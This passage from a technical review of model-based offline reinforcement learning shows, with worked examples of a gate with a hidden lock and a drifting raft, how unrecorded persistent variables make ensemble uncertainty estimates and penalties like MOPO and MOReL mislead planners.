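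Part of the bias comes from the type of model, which may be unable to represent the truth. Jiménez and colleagues think that this matters less for neural networks, which can represent almost any function, than the bias that comes from finite data and from regularisation, the measures that keep a network from fitting every accident of its training data. To demonstrate it, they generated data from

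$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and the noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of $x^2$. Below $x = 0.4$ the curve goes through more than seven full waves and there is very little noise. Above 0.4 the curve is smooth and the noise is much larger. They then trained a probabilistic ensemble on these data.

On the left, regularisation kept the ensemble from recovering the curve. Its learned variance there was much too high, although the data were almost free of noise, and its disagreement stayed low. The arithmetic is simple. If the true mean is $f$ and a member predicts $\mu$, the variance that best fits the data is

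$$\sigma^2 + (f-\mu)^2,$$

so the member's own error adds to its estimate of the noise. At $x = 0.1$, for example, the noise variance is 0.0001 and the curve is at about −0.93. A member that predicted 0 there would fit the data best with a variance of about 0.86, nearly all of it due to its own mistake. Jiménez and colleagues found the same problem on a real data set and with other ways of estimating uncertainty. Heiss and colleagues likewise say that ensembles with too much regularisation usually overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

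The fixed gate shows the same symptoms for a different reason. The sine curve depends only on $x$, which is in the data, so a less regularised network or a larger data set would bring the predictions closer to it. The predictions at the gate have no bias to remove, because 0.5 is already the right probability given the recorded inputs. Jiménez and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty by $p(y \mid x)$ for the given inputs, so by their definition the gate's variance is still aleatoric and their criticism of ensembles doesn't apply to it.

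The same goes for the usual remedy of using more expressive models. Heiss and colleagues note that a poor fit is no longer confused with noise once the models are expressive enough. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* adds that, with unlimited data, a larger class of models can reduce the bias, but the aleatoric uncertainty is the same for every class. At the gate, therefore, only changing the inputs can lower the learned variance.

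This difference gives a partial test. If a more flexible model has a lower error on held-out transitions and its learned variance also falls, some of the supposed noise was bias. If several flexible models level off at the same error, bias is an unlikely explanation, but the remaining variation could still come from a worn latch or a hidden lock. Jiménez and colleagues recommend assessing bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and treating any estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound.

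Another source of uncertainty on their list, distributional uncertainty, is also relevant to the gate. They use the term for cases where $p(y \mid x)$ differs between training and use. In the log of single pushes, half of all pushes open the gate. If a policy pushes the fixed gate again after a failure, the second push always fails because the gate is locked. The observed state and action are the same as before, but the probability of opening has dropped from 0.5 to 0. An ensemble that receives only the observed state and action cannot detect this change.

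### A coin that needs a different kind of data

Several recent works conclude that the trouble comes from having only two categories. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* finds that popular definitions directly contradict each other. Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, attribute the incoherence to researchers using two words for too many distinct quantities. They also conclude that the usual information-based measure of epistemic uncertainty can be a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove in the long run.

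*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this point with an example of a coin tossed in two regions, which we can picture as two tables. Tosses at table 0 are fair, while tosses at table 1 are either all heads or all tails, depending on a hidden bit $J$ that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All the training data come from table 0, and the task is to predict a toss at table 1.

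The usual measure works with entropy instead of variance. Let $D_n$ be a data set of $n$ tosses and $Y_\star$ the toss to be predicted. Averaged over data sets, the uncertainty splits into

$$\underbrace{H(Y_\star \mid D_n)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(Y_\star \mid J, D_n)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(J; Y_\star \mid D_n)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The last term, the mutual information, is how much learning $J$ would reduce the uncertainty about the toss. In this example the total uncertainty is $\log 2$, or one bit. Anyone who knew $J$ could predict the toss with certainty, so the aleatoric term is zero and the epistemic term is the whole $\log 2$. Tosses at table 0 are independent of $J$, so even ten million of them leave the epistemic term unchanged. A single toss at table 1 reveals $J$ and reduces the epistemic term to zero.

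Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that vanishes with more training data. The uncertainty about table 1 never vanishes, so by this definition it would have to be aleatoric, although the measure gives an aleatoric part of zero. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition.

Young expects most practitioners to object, if asked, that they don't take the definition so literally, and that "reducible" means reducible by some data or other. Young replies that they must then specify which data, and that in practice they commonly assume, without saying so, more data of the same kind. For example, some active-learning systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more samples from the original source, and researchers often validate an estimator by showing that its output shrinks as the data set grows. The reply is fair, since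 both practices would go wrong at table 1 whatever their designers meant by "reducible".

Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts. The aleatoric part remains even when $J$ is known. More data from the original source can remove the sample-reducible epistemic part, while the mechanism-reducible epistemic part goes away only if the data come from somewhere else or from a different procedure. (Young also calculates how quickly different kinds of new data remove it.)

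The fixed gate fits this scheme. When an agent arrives at a new gate, $J$ is the setting of that gate's lock. The 10,000 logged episodes involved other locks, so their results are like tosses at table 0, and we would learn nothing about this lock from a million more. A push at the new gate is like a toss at table 1. The $\log 2$ of uncertainty here is mechanism-reducible, whereas at the random gate the same amount is aleatoric. Akhauri and colleagues' usage separates the two gates too, but Young's also specifies what data would help, namely more than one push in the same episode.

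Still, the mutual information has a value only after the modeller has named a hidden variable $J$ and described how it affects the outcome. A modeller who suspected only a worn latch would include no such variable, and would classify the whole $\log 2$ as aleatoric from the same logged data. So Young's third category improves the vocabulary, but the classification still depends on the modeller, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen described.

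### What disagreement measures instead

If an ensemble represented the possible values of $J$, half of its members would predict that the fixed gate always opens and the other half that it never does. With an even number of members, the learned variance would be 0 and the variance of the means 0.25. In a real ensemble, the learned variance is very close to 0.25 and the variance of the means is very close to 0, with the same total.

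Young proves that good training causes this. If the networks can represent the best possible forecast, only one forecast minimises the loss, and every training run approaches it, then disagreement tends to zero, however many members there are, while the mutual information does not change. The best forecast gives weight to each possible value of $J$, because a member that assigned all its probability to one value would have infinite loss the first time a gate did the opposite. Heiss and colleagues compare an ensemble with low disagreement and high learned variance to several doctors who all say they are too uncertain to make a diagnosis.

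Young confirmed the result in an experiment with a noisier version of the coin problem, in which a toss at table 1 follows $J$ only 90% of the time, so the true epistemic term is 0.3681 nats (one bit is about 0.693 nats). Each training example was a new task with its own $J$. The network received twelve uninformative tosses and had to predict one at table 1. This closely resembles the log of the fixed gate, where each episode has its own lock and the recorded state contains no information about it. Across ten repetitions with eight networks each, the ensemble's average estimate of the epistemic term fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. The early figure was no more informative than the late one, because it came from the networks' random starting weights.

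The proof covers cases where the data determine a single best predictor. A second theorem deals with the opposite extreme, where many predictors fit the data perfectly. Consider a linear model with more weights than data points, trained by gradient descent on data without noise. Training adjusts the weights only along the directions that the data constrain and leaves the rest of each member's random start unchanged. The variance of the members' predictions at an input $x_\star$ is then

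$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x_\star\rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the starting weights and $P_N x_\star$ is the part of $x_\star$ that lies outside the directions covered by the data. If the true weights came from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, the correct variance would be $\tau^2\lVert P_N x_\star\rVert^2$. Disagreement is therefore wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, and someone who doubled the scale of the starting weights would get four times the disagreement from the same data. In simulations with 60 weights, 20 data points and 256 members, the formula matched the observed variance with a median error of 1.9%. The ensemble gave the right answer only where $\alpha$ happened to equal $\tau$.

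Young concludes from the two theorems that disagreement tracks the training procedure, not the epistemic term. This seems a little harsh for the linear model, where disagreement has the wrong scale but is proportional to the correct variance. It therefore still ranks inputs correctly, and tuning the weight $\lambda$ of an uncertainty penalty can partly correct the scale. When disagreement collapses, the ranking is lost too, and no choice of $\lambda$ will separate the fixed gate from the random one. Young places practical ensembles between these two extremes. A dynamics ensemble is probably closer to the collapse where the log is dense and closer to the linear model where the log is sparse, which would explain why it can detect unfamiliar states but still miss a hidden variable in familiar ones.

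### One push and several pushes

Whether the variation is noise or ignorance may not matter for a single decision. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention that Bayesian statisticians often argue that an agent forced to decide may have no use for the source of its uncertainty. Suppose that an open gate gives a reward of 1, a push reduces the reward by 0.3, and the agent may push once or walk away. The expected gain from pushing is 0.2 at either gate, so the agent should push at both, and calling the variation noise does no harm.

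This requires that the new gates are locked as often as the logged ones were, that the agent cannot inspect the lock first, and that the hidden variable did not influence which actions the log contains. If it did, it creates what some researchers call delphic uncertainty. For example, if people had mostly pushed gates they could see were unlocked, the logged success rate would be too high even for one push.

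The difference between the gates matters for a plan of several pushes, because the results are independent at the random gate but all the same at the fixed one. Over ten pushes, either gate opens five times on average, but the standard deviation is about 1.6 at the random gate and 5 at the fixed one. A model that treats each push as fresh noise still predicts the average reward correctly if the agent always pushes ten times and earns a reward for each opening. If the agent needs the gate to open only once, however, the model gives two pushes at the fixed gate a 75% chance of success, when the real chance is 50%. After one failed push, the model would still give the next a 50% chance, although that push cannot work.

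Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen thought the more important reason for getting the label right was that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and a modeller who mistakes it for noise may overlook the dependence. Their two examples concern the reliability of systems with several parts and reliability over time. The same problem arises with a bridge whose cables all came from one untested batch of steel. If the steel is poor, all the cables are weak, so an engineer who treated their strengths as independent would rely too much on the spare ones.

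The lock causes trouble in planning because its setting stays the same from one push to the next. If the setting were reset at random before every push, the fixed gate would behave just like the random gate to anyone who couldn't see it, and "noise" would be an adequate label for plans of any length. So a modeller who finds unexplained variation in a log should ask whether its cause could carry over from one step to the next, even if nobody can say whether the variation is truly random. Many causes carry over only for a while. A motor's unrecorded temperature, for example, will be nearly the same a second later but may be quite different after an hour. Treating it as fresh noise would be a mistake for a plan that lasts a few seconds, but much less of a mistake for predicting isolated movements an hour apart.

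## Finding the errors a planner can exploit

A planner compares sequences of actions, so it needs the probabilities of whole trajectories. A model can get these wrong even if it predicts each individual transition correctly. When a Markov model simulates several pushes of the fixed gate, it in effect redraws the state of the lock at random before each push. This makes plans that rely on trying again look much better than they are, along with plans that rely on random movements cancelling out.

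*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) points out that many methods of evaluating a new policy from a log are biased if the hidden variable persists over time, even when the logged actions did not depend on that variable, as in a randomised trial.

### How a rollout redraws the hidden variable

To simulate one step, a Markov model samples the next observed state from the averaged transition. This is equivalent to drawing a hidden value $h$ from $p_b(h \mid o,a)$ and then drawing the next observed state $o'$ from $p(o' \mid o,h,a)$. The rollout carries $o'$ forward but drops $h$, because the model has nowhere to store it. At the next step the model has to draw $h$ again, and the new value may contradict the old one.

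For a hidden variable that stays constant during an episode, and a fixed plan of $T$ actions, the model gives a trajectory the probability

$$\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\;\sum_h p_b(h \mid o_t,a_t)\,p(o_{t+1}\mid o_t,h,a_t),$$

while its real probability is

$$\sum_h p(h \mid o_0)\;\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(o_{t+1}\mid o_t,h,a_t).$$

The model averages over $h$ at every step, but the real process calls for averaging only once per episode. The two formulas agree for a single step with the same weights. For five failed pushes at the fixed gate, averaging at every step gives a probability of $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$, while averaging once gives $1/2$.

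The model has in effect joined transitions from different episodes, which is called trajectory stitching. Stitching is usually an advantage of offline reinforcement learning, because an algorithm can combine a logged episode that reaches a useful state with another that starts there and earns a high reward. At the fixed gate, however, joining a failed push from one episode to a successful push from another produces a trajectory that is impossible with any real gate. *Offline RL with Observation Histories* (2023) proves that when a policy has to rely on past observations, offline learning cannot benefit from stitching in the worst case, and so may need a lot of data.

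### Repeated attempts at the gate

Suppose that opening the gate gives a reward of 1, each push reduces the reward by 0.05, and the agent may push up to five times, stopping when the gate opens. At the start it can instead choose a safe route worth 0.6. The model has learned from single pushes that each one succeeds with probability 0.5, so it predicts that the gate will open with probability $1-(1/2)^5 = 0.969$. The expected number of pushes is $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{16} = 1.94$, which reduces the reward by about 0.10. The predicted value is therefore 0.87, and the planner chooses the gate.

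At the random gate this is correct. The fixed gate is unlocked in half of all episodes, and then it opens at once and the agent earns 0.95. In the other half it is locked, and the agent pushes it five times and loses 0.25. The real chance of success is 0.50 and the real value is 0.35, so the planner has rejected a better route.

The error depends on how many pushes the plan allows:

| Pushes allowed | Predicted chance of opening | Real chance at the fixed gate | Predicted value | Real value at the fixed gate |
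|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.675 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.788 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.500 | 0.844 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.500 | 0.872 | 0.350 |

With one push, the model is exactly right and the planner would take the safe route. Each further push raises the predicted value but lowers the real one.

Planning again after each step doesn't help. Many planners carry out only the first action of a plan and then make a new one, which Perez and colleagues say makes them more tolerant of a model's errors. But after a failed push the agent observes a shut gate again, and the model still predicts 0.5, so the agent pushes until it runs out of attempts. If the safe route stayed available, the best plan would be to push once and leave if that failed, which is worth 0.75. The planner would still use all five pushes before leaving, and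 would earn 0.65.

Short rollouts don't help either. Methods that simulate only a few steps use a learned value function to account for the rest, and this function also takes only the observed state. If $V_k$ is the value of standing at a shut gate with $k$ pushes left, the model gives

$$V_k = -0.05 + 0.5\times 1 + 0.5\,V_{k-1}, \qquad V_0 = 0 .$$

Each calculation simulates a single push, yet five of them in turn give $V_5 = 0.872$, the same value as a full rollout.

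### Movements that cancel only in the model

The raft shows the same error in a continuous quantity. Over $T$ steps, the model adds up the variance of 1.01 that it learned for a single step, as if the movements were independent:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{model}} = T(\sigma_h^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2) = 25 \times 1.01 = 25.25 .$$

The real current runs the same way throughout, so its contributions add up before squaring:

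$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{real}} = T^2\sigma_h^2 + T\sigma_\varepsilon^2 = 625 + 0.25 = 625.25 .$$

After 25 minutes, the predicted standard deviation of the raft's position is about 5 metres, and the real one is about 25. In a rollout the current keeps reversing, so most of the movement cancels. A real raft ends up about 25 metres away in one direction or the other, give or take half a metre. The model predicts about a 5% chance that the raft will be more than 10 metres from its starting point, when this is nearly certain.

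Suppose the raft's owner earns 1 if the raft is within 10 metres after 25 minutes, and can pay 0.2 for an anchor that will hold it. Under the model, drifting freely is worth 0.95 and using the anchor is worth 0.80, so the planner chooses to drift, although the real value of drifting is almost zero.

A more flexible output distribution, with peaks at $+1$ and $-1$, does little to change this, because a rollout would still draw one of the two values independently and with equal probability every minute. It would predict about a 4% chance of ending more than 10 metres away.

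Underestimated variance is a familiar problem in planning. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) compares two methods of calculating long-term predictions for a controller that swings up a pole on a cart. The method that needs less computation tended to underestimate the variance, and its success rate was about 83%, compared with about 95% for the more accurate method. A more accurate calculation wouldn't help with the raft, because the model's variance is already right for each step and the rollout correctly adds up steps that are independent under the model.

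### Why the search leads to these plans

When the model is wrong about repeated attempts, it always underestimates the chance that they all fail. Let $p_h$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds when the hidden variable is $h$, and suppose $h$ doesn't change between attempts. The real chance that $n$ attempts all fail is the average of $(1-p_h)^n$ over $h$. A model that has learned the average success rate $\bar p$ predicts $(1-\bar p)^n$. By Jensen's inequality, the real chance is never smaller than the predicted one, and it is larger whenever $p_h$ varies and $n$ is at least 2.

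The hidden variable does not have to determine the outcome completely. If half the gates opened with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1, five pushes on the same gate would all fail about 30% of the time, while the model would predict 3%.

In ordinary model exploitation, the model overrates some plans and underrates others, and the search picks the overrated ones. Here the model overrates a whole class of plans, and the largest overestimates become available when the planner can choose longer plans. Yu and colleagues worried mainly about policies that move into regions far from the log, but a planner at the fixed gate can stay with a state and action that appear together in the log 10,000 times.

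The theory behind the penalised methods doesn't rule this out. Yu and colleagues' identity expresses the difference between predicted and real return as a sum of one-step errors. At the fixed gate, the model's prediction exactly matches how often single pushes succeed. If that frequency is taken as the true transition probability, the sum is zero, but the actual difference is 0.52. The identity fails because it assumes that the real process is Markov in the model's state, so that each observed state has a single real value. But for an agent that will use all its pushes, a shut gate is worth 0.35 before the first push and −0.20 after one failure. An uncertainty penalty based on even a perfect measure of one-step error would therefore be zero here.

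### Coverage of actions and coverage of histories

People often judge a log by its coverage, or how well it represents what a new policy would do. In *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, Zhang and Jiang (2025) recall the standard result for a fully observed process. A moderate amount of data is enough to evaluate a new policy if each state-action pair is at most a fixed factor more frequent under that policy than in the log. The log of single pushes has excellent coverage by this standard. But a plan to push again depends on what happens after a failed push, and the log contains no second pushes. It covers (shut gate, push) but not (shut gate after a failed push, push).

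If the whole history is treated as the state, the comparison is between how often the policy and the logged behavior produce entire sequences. Zhang and Jiang note that the ratio of these frequencies grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Suppose the people in the log pushed a shut gate with probability 1/2 and otherwise walked away. A policy that always pushes is 32 times as likely as they were to push a locked gate five times, and about a million times as likely to push it twenty times.

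*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that this ratio is the same as the weight used in importance sampling, an older method that reweights each logged episode by how likely the new policy was to choose its actions. Most newer methods then lose their advantage over it. However, Bruns-Smith mentions that importance sampling can remain unbiased when the hidden variable persists, provided the logged actions did not depend on that variable. It reweights whole episodes, so it never joins a failure at one gate to a success at another from a different episode.

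Covering every history may not be necessary. Zhang and Jiang use a weaker condition called belief coverage. A belief here is the set of probabilities that a history implies for the hidden states. They average $b\,b^{\top}$ over the logged histories, where $b$ is the belief vector, and require the smallest singular value of the result to be bounded away from zero. Before the first push, the belief is always $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, so the smallest singular value is 0. Before a second push, the belief is $(1,0)$ after a success or $(0,1)$ after a failure, and the value is $\tfrac12$. Episodes of two pushes therefore distinguish the hidden states well. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) also separates belief coverage from action coverage, which only requires the log to give every available action a non-negligible probability.

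A Markov model cannot make proper use of these histories, even when the log includes them. Suppose each logged episode at the fixed gate ends when the gate opens or after five pushes. An unlocked gate contributes one success and a locked one contributes five failures, so the model learns a success rate of 1/6. It now estimates the value of a single push at 0.12 (the real value is 0.45) and of five pushes at 0.42 (the real value is 0.35). With the longer log, the model underestimates the first push but still overestimates the later ones.

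### Keeping one member for a whole rollout

Chua and colleagues recognised that some uncertainty should persist through a rollout. Their planner, PETS, simulates each candidate plan with 20 particles, each following one possible trajectory. In the TS1 variant, every particle switches to a randomly chosen ensemble member at each step. In TS∞, each particle keeps the same member throughout, because the members are different guesses about one real transition function, which doesn't change from step to step.

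TS∞ would solve the problem if the members represented different locks. If half predicted that the gate always opens and half that it never does, TS∞ would give the correct 50% chance of success after five pushes, while TS1 would mix the two predictions and give 97%. But members trained on single pushes all predict about 0.5. Keeping the same member fixes the probability at, say, 0.497 for the whole rollout, but the particle still draws a new outcome at every push. If the members' probabilities have a variance of 0.000025, TS∞ raises the predicted chance of five failures from 3.125% to about 3.128%. For the raft, members whose mean movements differ by 0.01 metres per step increase the standard deviation after 25 steps from 5.02 to 5.03 metres. TS∞ preserves disagreement between members, but the members have learned the effect of the lock or the current as variance, and each particle draws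 new noise from it at every step.

Chua and colleagues found that how they simulated uncertainty made only a small difference on their tasks, and that the type of model mattered more. Perez and colleagues later tried a PETS-style ensemble on a simulated four-legged robot with one unresponsive leg. The ensemble learned from robots with different faulty legs but had no variable for which leg was faulty, and it did worse than separate models trained on each task. This fits the calculation for the gates, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden leg fault, because the required walking direction was hidden too.

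*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on fixed members. It uses an ensemble of 100, keeps the same member throughout each rollout, and subtracts no penalty. A rollout stops early only when the members' disagreement exceeds the largest value found in the log, so it often runs for 64 to 512 steps. The method set new best scores on 7 of 33 benchmark logs, and its long rollouts reduced value overestimation.

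Their analysis assumes a fully observed process, in which the log determines the model wherever there is enough data. At the fixed gate, the members' predictions would agree, so the rollout would continue, and each further push would sample again whether the gate is locked. Their policy has a memory, but it would probably not learn to stop pushing after a failure, because in these rollouts a failed push gives almost no information about whether the next one will succeed.

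### When the averaged model does no harm

One-step decisions are safe, as the single push showed, if the new situations have the same mix of hidden values as the log. Longer plans are safe if the environment redraws the hidden variable independently at every step. Bruns-Smith shows that the observed states then form their own Markov decision process with the averaged transition, and that a policy which uses only the observed state has the same value in this process as in the full one. Bruns-Smith's example is a central bank that adjusts interest rates in response to oil-price shocks. If earthquakes in oil fields cause the shocks, treating them as independent from one quarter to the next may be reasonable. But a patient's socio-economic status is unlikely to change between hospital visits, and Bruns-Smith thinks that unrecorded variables in medicine are almost always highly persistent.

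Many variables lie between these extremes. If the raft's current reversed with probability 0.1 each minute, the real standard deviation after 25 minutes would be about 13.6 metres, nearly three times the model's 5 metres. The model would be correct if the current reversed with probability 0.5, because each minute's direction would then be independent of the last.

Whether the planner can exploit the error also depends on the reward. The model predicts the raft's average final position correctly, so a reward proportional to that position would cause no trouble, but a reward for staying within 10 metres would.

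### When the model is too pessimistic

A model that redraws the hidden variable at each attempt underestimates plans that need the same favourable condition several times in a row. Suppose a delivery robot must get through the fixed gate five times, with one push allowed each time. The real chance of success is 50%, because an unlocked gate opens every time, but the model predicts 1/32, or about 3%. If completing the job is worth 1, a planner using this model would prefer an alternative worth 0.2, even though the job's true expected value is 0.5.

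*Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, 2024) presents a problem with a similar effect. An agent walks down a corridor, losing reward with each step, and wins a prize if it reaches a certain place just as a status light reaches full brightness. The light follows a fixed pattern that depends on its last two levels, but the model receives only the current one. Two other lights, the prize lights, turn on together when the agent wins. Nothing in the problem is random, yet the best-fitting Markov model gives each prize light a probability of 1/3 of turning on as the agent arrives. Because the model samples the lights separately, it gives a probability of only 1/9 to both turning on together. In a version with ten prize lights, the probability of all ten turning on falls to 1 in 59,049.

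Agents that planned with this model did not learn a good policy, even when they simulated only one step. An agent that learned action values without a model did learn to walk to the end and keep re-entering the prize location until it won.

The missing memory accounts for the 1/3, and sampling the lights separately accounts for the rest. Separate sampling is harmless in a deterministic process if the model receives the full state, because every variable is then certain. But a hidden variable can make several observed quantities move together, and a model that samples those quantities separately in effect draws a new value of the hidden variable for each one within a single step. The Gaussian networks that Chua and colleagues describe can have the same flaw, since they may predict a variance for each quantity but no correlation between them. For example, such a model would predict that two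 rafts in the same current drift apart.

Pessimistic errors are harder to notice after deployment than optimistic ones. Operators can see the failures when a policy keeps pushing a locked gate, but if it rejects the delivery job, they never see the successes that would show the model is wrong.

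## Checking what each uncertainty penalty registers

An uncertainty penalty subtracts $\lambda u(s,a)$ from the predicted reward, so it can protect against a hidden variable only if $u$ is large where that variable matters. Penalties based on disagreement barely rise at the fixed gate, and the planner keeps pushing. Penalties that include the learned variance rise sharply there, but they are exactly as large at the random gate, where the model is right.

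### The main choices for u

Take an ensemble of $M$ members that predicts a single quantity, where member $m$ outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_m$. The penalties in common use are variations on four formulas:

$$u_{\text{learned}} = \max_m \sigma_m, \qquad u_{\text{pair}} = \max_{m,n}\,|\mu_m-\mu_n|,$$

$$u_{\text{means}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}, \qquad u_{\text{total}} = \sigma_* .$$

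Yu and colleagues use $u_{\text{learned}}$ in *MOPO*. When the state has several coordinates, they combine each member's spreads into one number by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. They wanted an estimate that captures both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, but the formula leaves out the members' means and uses the ensemble only to take the largest of several spreads. This probably still helps in unfamiliar states, where a network's variance output can take arbitrary values and the largest of several is likely to be high. Yu and colleagues use the symbol for a covariance matrix but call the result a standard deviation, and someone who implements it as a variance will need a different $\lambda$.

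*MOReL* compares $u_{\text{pair}}$ with a threshold instead of subtracting it. This penalty does not depend on the learned variance. The standard deviation of the means, $u_{\text{means}}$, is the most direct measure of disagreement. Ni and colleagues use it to decide when to cut off a rollout. $u_{\text{total}}$ is the square root of the ensemble's total variance, so it combines the learned variance with disagreement. Some implementations use the total variance itself.

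After 10,000 single pushes at either gate, each ensemble member predicts a standard deviation of 0.5, and the members' means differ by about 0.005. So disagreement makes up only one ten-thousandth of the total variance. The table shows each penalty for one push and the $\lambda$ above which the planner chooses the safe route over the gate. The entries are the same for both gates.

| Penalty | $u$ after 10,000 episodes | $u$ after a million | $\lambda$ needed after 10,000 | $\lambda$ needed after a million |
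|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest learned standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Largest pairwise difference, four members | 0.010 | 0.001 | 14 | 136 |
| Standard deviation of the means | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 28 | 281 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

### What it takes to stop the pushing

The values of $\lambda$ follow from the payoffs of the example. The model expects each push to bring in 0.5 and cost 0.05, and it expects to make 1.94 pushes on average. With the penalty, the predicted value of the gate is therefore

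$$1.94 \times (0.45 - \lambda u),$$

which equals 0.87 without a penalty and falls to 0.6, the value of the safe route, when $\lambda u$ reaches 0.14. A disagreement of 0.005 requires a $\lambda$ of about 28.

Setting $\lambda$ to 28 would make the rest of the log almost useless. Suppose the log also contains only 100 attempts at a second door, half of them successful. The members' means would differ by about 0.05 there, so the penalty per attempt would be 1.4, more than the whole reward for getting through. The threshold in *MOReL* has the same problem, because a value low enough to mark the fixed gate as unknown, about 0.01, would also rule out almost everything that the log covers less thoroughly. More data makes this worse. With a hundred times as many episodes, the necessary $\lambda$ would be ten times as large, although the real value of pushing would still be 0.35.

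Rescaling the penalty doesn't solve the problem either. *UNIQ* (2026), which penalises the spread of learned values rather than of learned dynamics, rescales its penalty so that one setting can be used on several tasks, because the size of ensemble disagreement varies from task to task. But rescaling preserves the order of the penalties within a task, so the gate, with 10,000 logged pushes, would still have one of the smallest.

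With a penalty on learned variance, a $\lambda$ of about 0.28 is enough to make the planner switch from the fixed gate to the safe route, which raises its real return from 0.35 to 0.6. At the random gate, the same $\lambda$ lowers the return from 0.87 to 0.6. If the agent will meet both kinds of gate and the log doesn't distinguish them, pushing is better on average when fewer than about 52% are fixed, and the safe route is better otherwise. A log of single pushes isn't enough to determine the share of fixed gates.

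Even with a well-chosen $\lambda$, the planner cannot learn the sensible plan of pushing once and leaving after a failure, because a penalty that depends only on the observed state and action is the same for every push. If the safe route stays available, the planner will either use all five pushes or never push, and it switches to never pushing when $\lambda u$ passes 0.15. At the fixed gate, using all five pushes earns 0.65 on average and never pushing earns 0.6, while the sensible plan would earn 0.75. A strong variance penalty therefore lowers the real return even at the gate where the model is wrong.

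A disagreement penalty can also give the right answer by accident. For the raft with the unrecorded current, the members' mean movements differ by about 0.01 metres per minute. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty for drifting adds up to 0.25 over 25 minutes. The model predicts a return only 0.15 higher for drifting than for using the anchor, so if using the anchor has no penalty, the planner will correctly choose the anchor. But the penalty is this large only because there are just 10,000 observations. With a million, it would fall to 0.025 and the planner would let the raft drift away.

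### Where the return guarantee fails

The theory behind *MOPO* says that the penalised return is a lower bound on the real one, but the fixed gate breaks this bound. The guarantee requires that, for every state and action,

$$d\big(\hat T(s,a),\,T(s,a)\big) \le u(s,a),$$

where $\hat T(s,a)$ is the model's distribution over next states, $T(s,a)$ is the real one and $d$ is a distance between distributions. Yu and colleagues offer a choice of distances. If rewards never exceed $r_{\max}$ in size, the total variation distance works, with $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. If the value function changes only gradually from one state to nearby ones, they can use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a deterministic environment with a deterministic model, this is just the distance between the predicted next state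 and the real one. They prefer total variation, because bounded rewards are a mild assumption and nobody can usually verify that the value function is gradual.

The inequality penalizes only errors in the transition distribution. A model that has learned a random process exactly has a distance of zero, so the theory requires no penalty at the random gate. The penalty of 0.5 used there in practice comes from including aleatoric uncertainty, which the guarantee doesn't require.

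At the fixed gate, the observed state "shut" has no single real distribution $T(s,a)$, because a failed push changes the chance that the next one will succeed. If we use the averaged transition as $T$, a penalty close to zero satisfies the inequality, and the guarantee would imply that five pushes have a real return of at least about 0.87, but their real return is 0.35. The error is in the first step of the proof, which compares the model with the real environment by simulating the first few steps and then switching to the real environment for the rest. This works if the state at the switch determines what happens afterwards. But a simulated failure doesn't include a lock setting, so the proof assumes that the next real push has an even chance of succeeding, while a real failure means that the lock is shut.

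A modeller who knows about the lock can repair the guarantee by treating each setting as a separate environment. An unlocked gate opens with probability 1 and a locked one with probability 0, so the model's 0.5 is at a total variation distance of 0.5 from both. The observed state has the Markov property within each environment, so the proof works. At the locked gate, the model overestimates the result of a push by up to 0.6, which a penalty of 0.5 covers if $\lambda$ is 1.2. Five pushes then have a penalised return of about −0.29, just below the real return of −0.25 at a locked gate.

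So at this gate the learned standard deviation, with a large enough $\lambda$, happens to give a valid bound for each lock setting, but it doesn't in general. If only 1% of gates were locked, the learned standard deviation would be about 0.10, while the model's distance from the behaviour of a locked gate would be 0.99. The average loss would be small because locked gates are rare, but the penalty would be much too low for someone who has to guarantee safety at each gate. Only knowledge from outside the log would justify demanding a bound for each lock setting.

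*MOReL* relies on the same premise. Kidambi and colleagues define a state-action pair as known if the modeller can guarantee that the learned and real distributions are within a total variation distance $\alpha$. They say this guarantee depends on enough data near the pair and a good representation. But the practical test uses only the largest difference between ensemble members' predictions. After 10,000 pushes, it will classify the fixed gate as known under any usable threshold, and the theorem's bound on the difference between predicted and real returns will then be close to zero.

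### How the penalties compared on benchmarks

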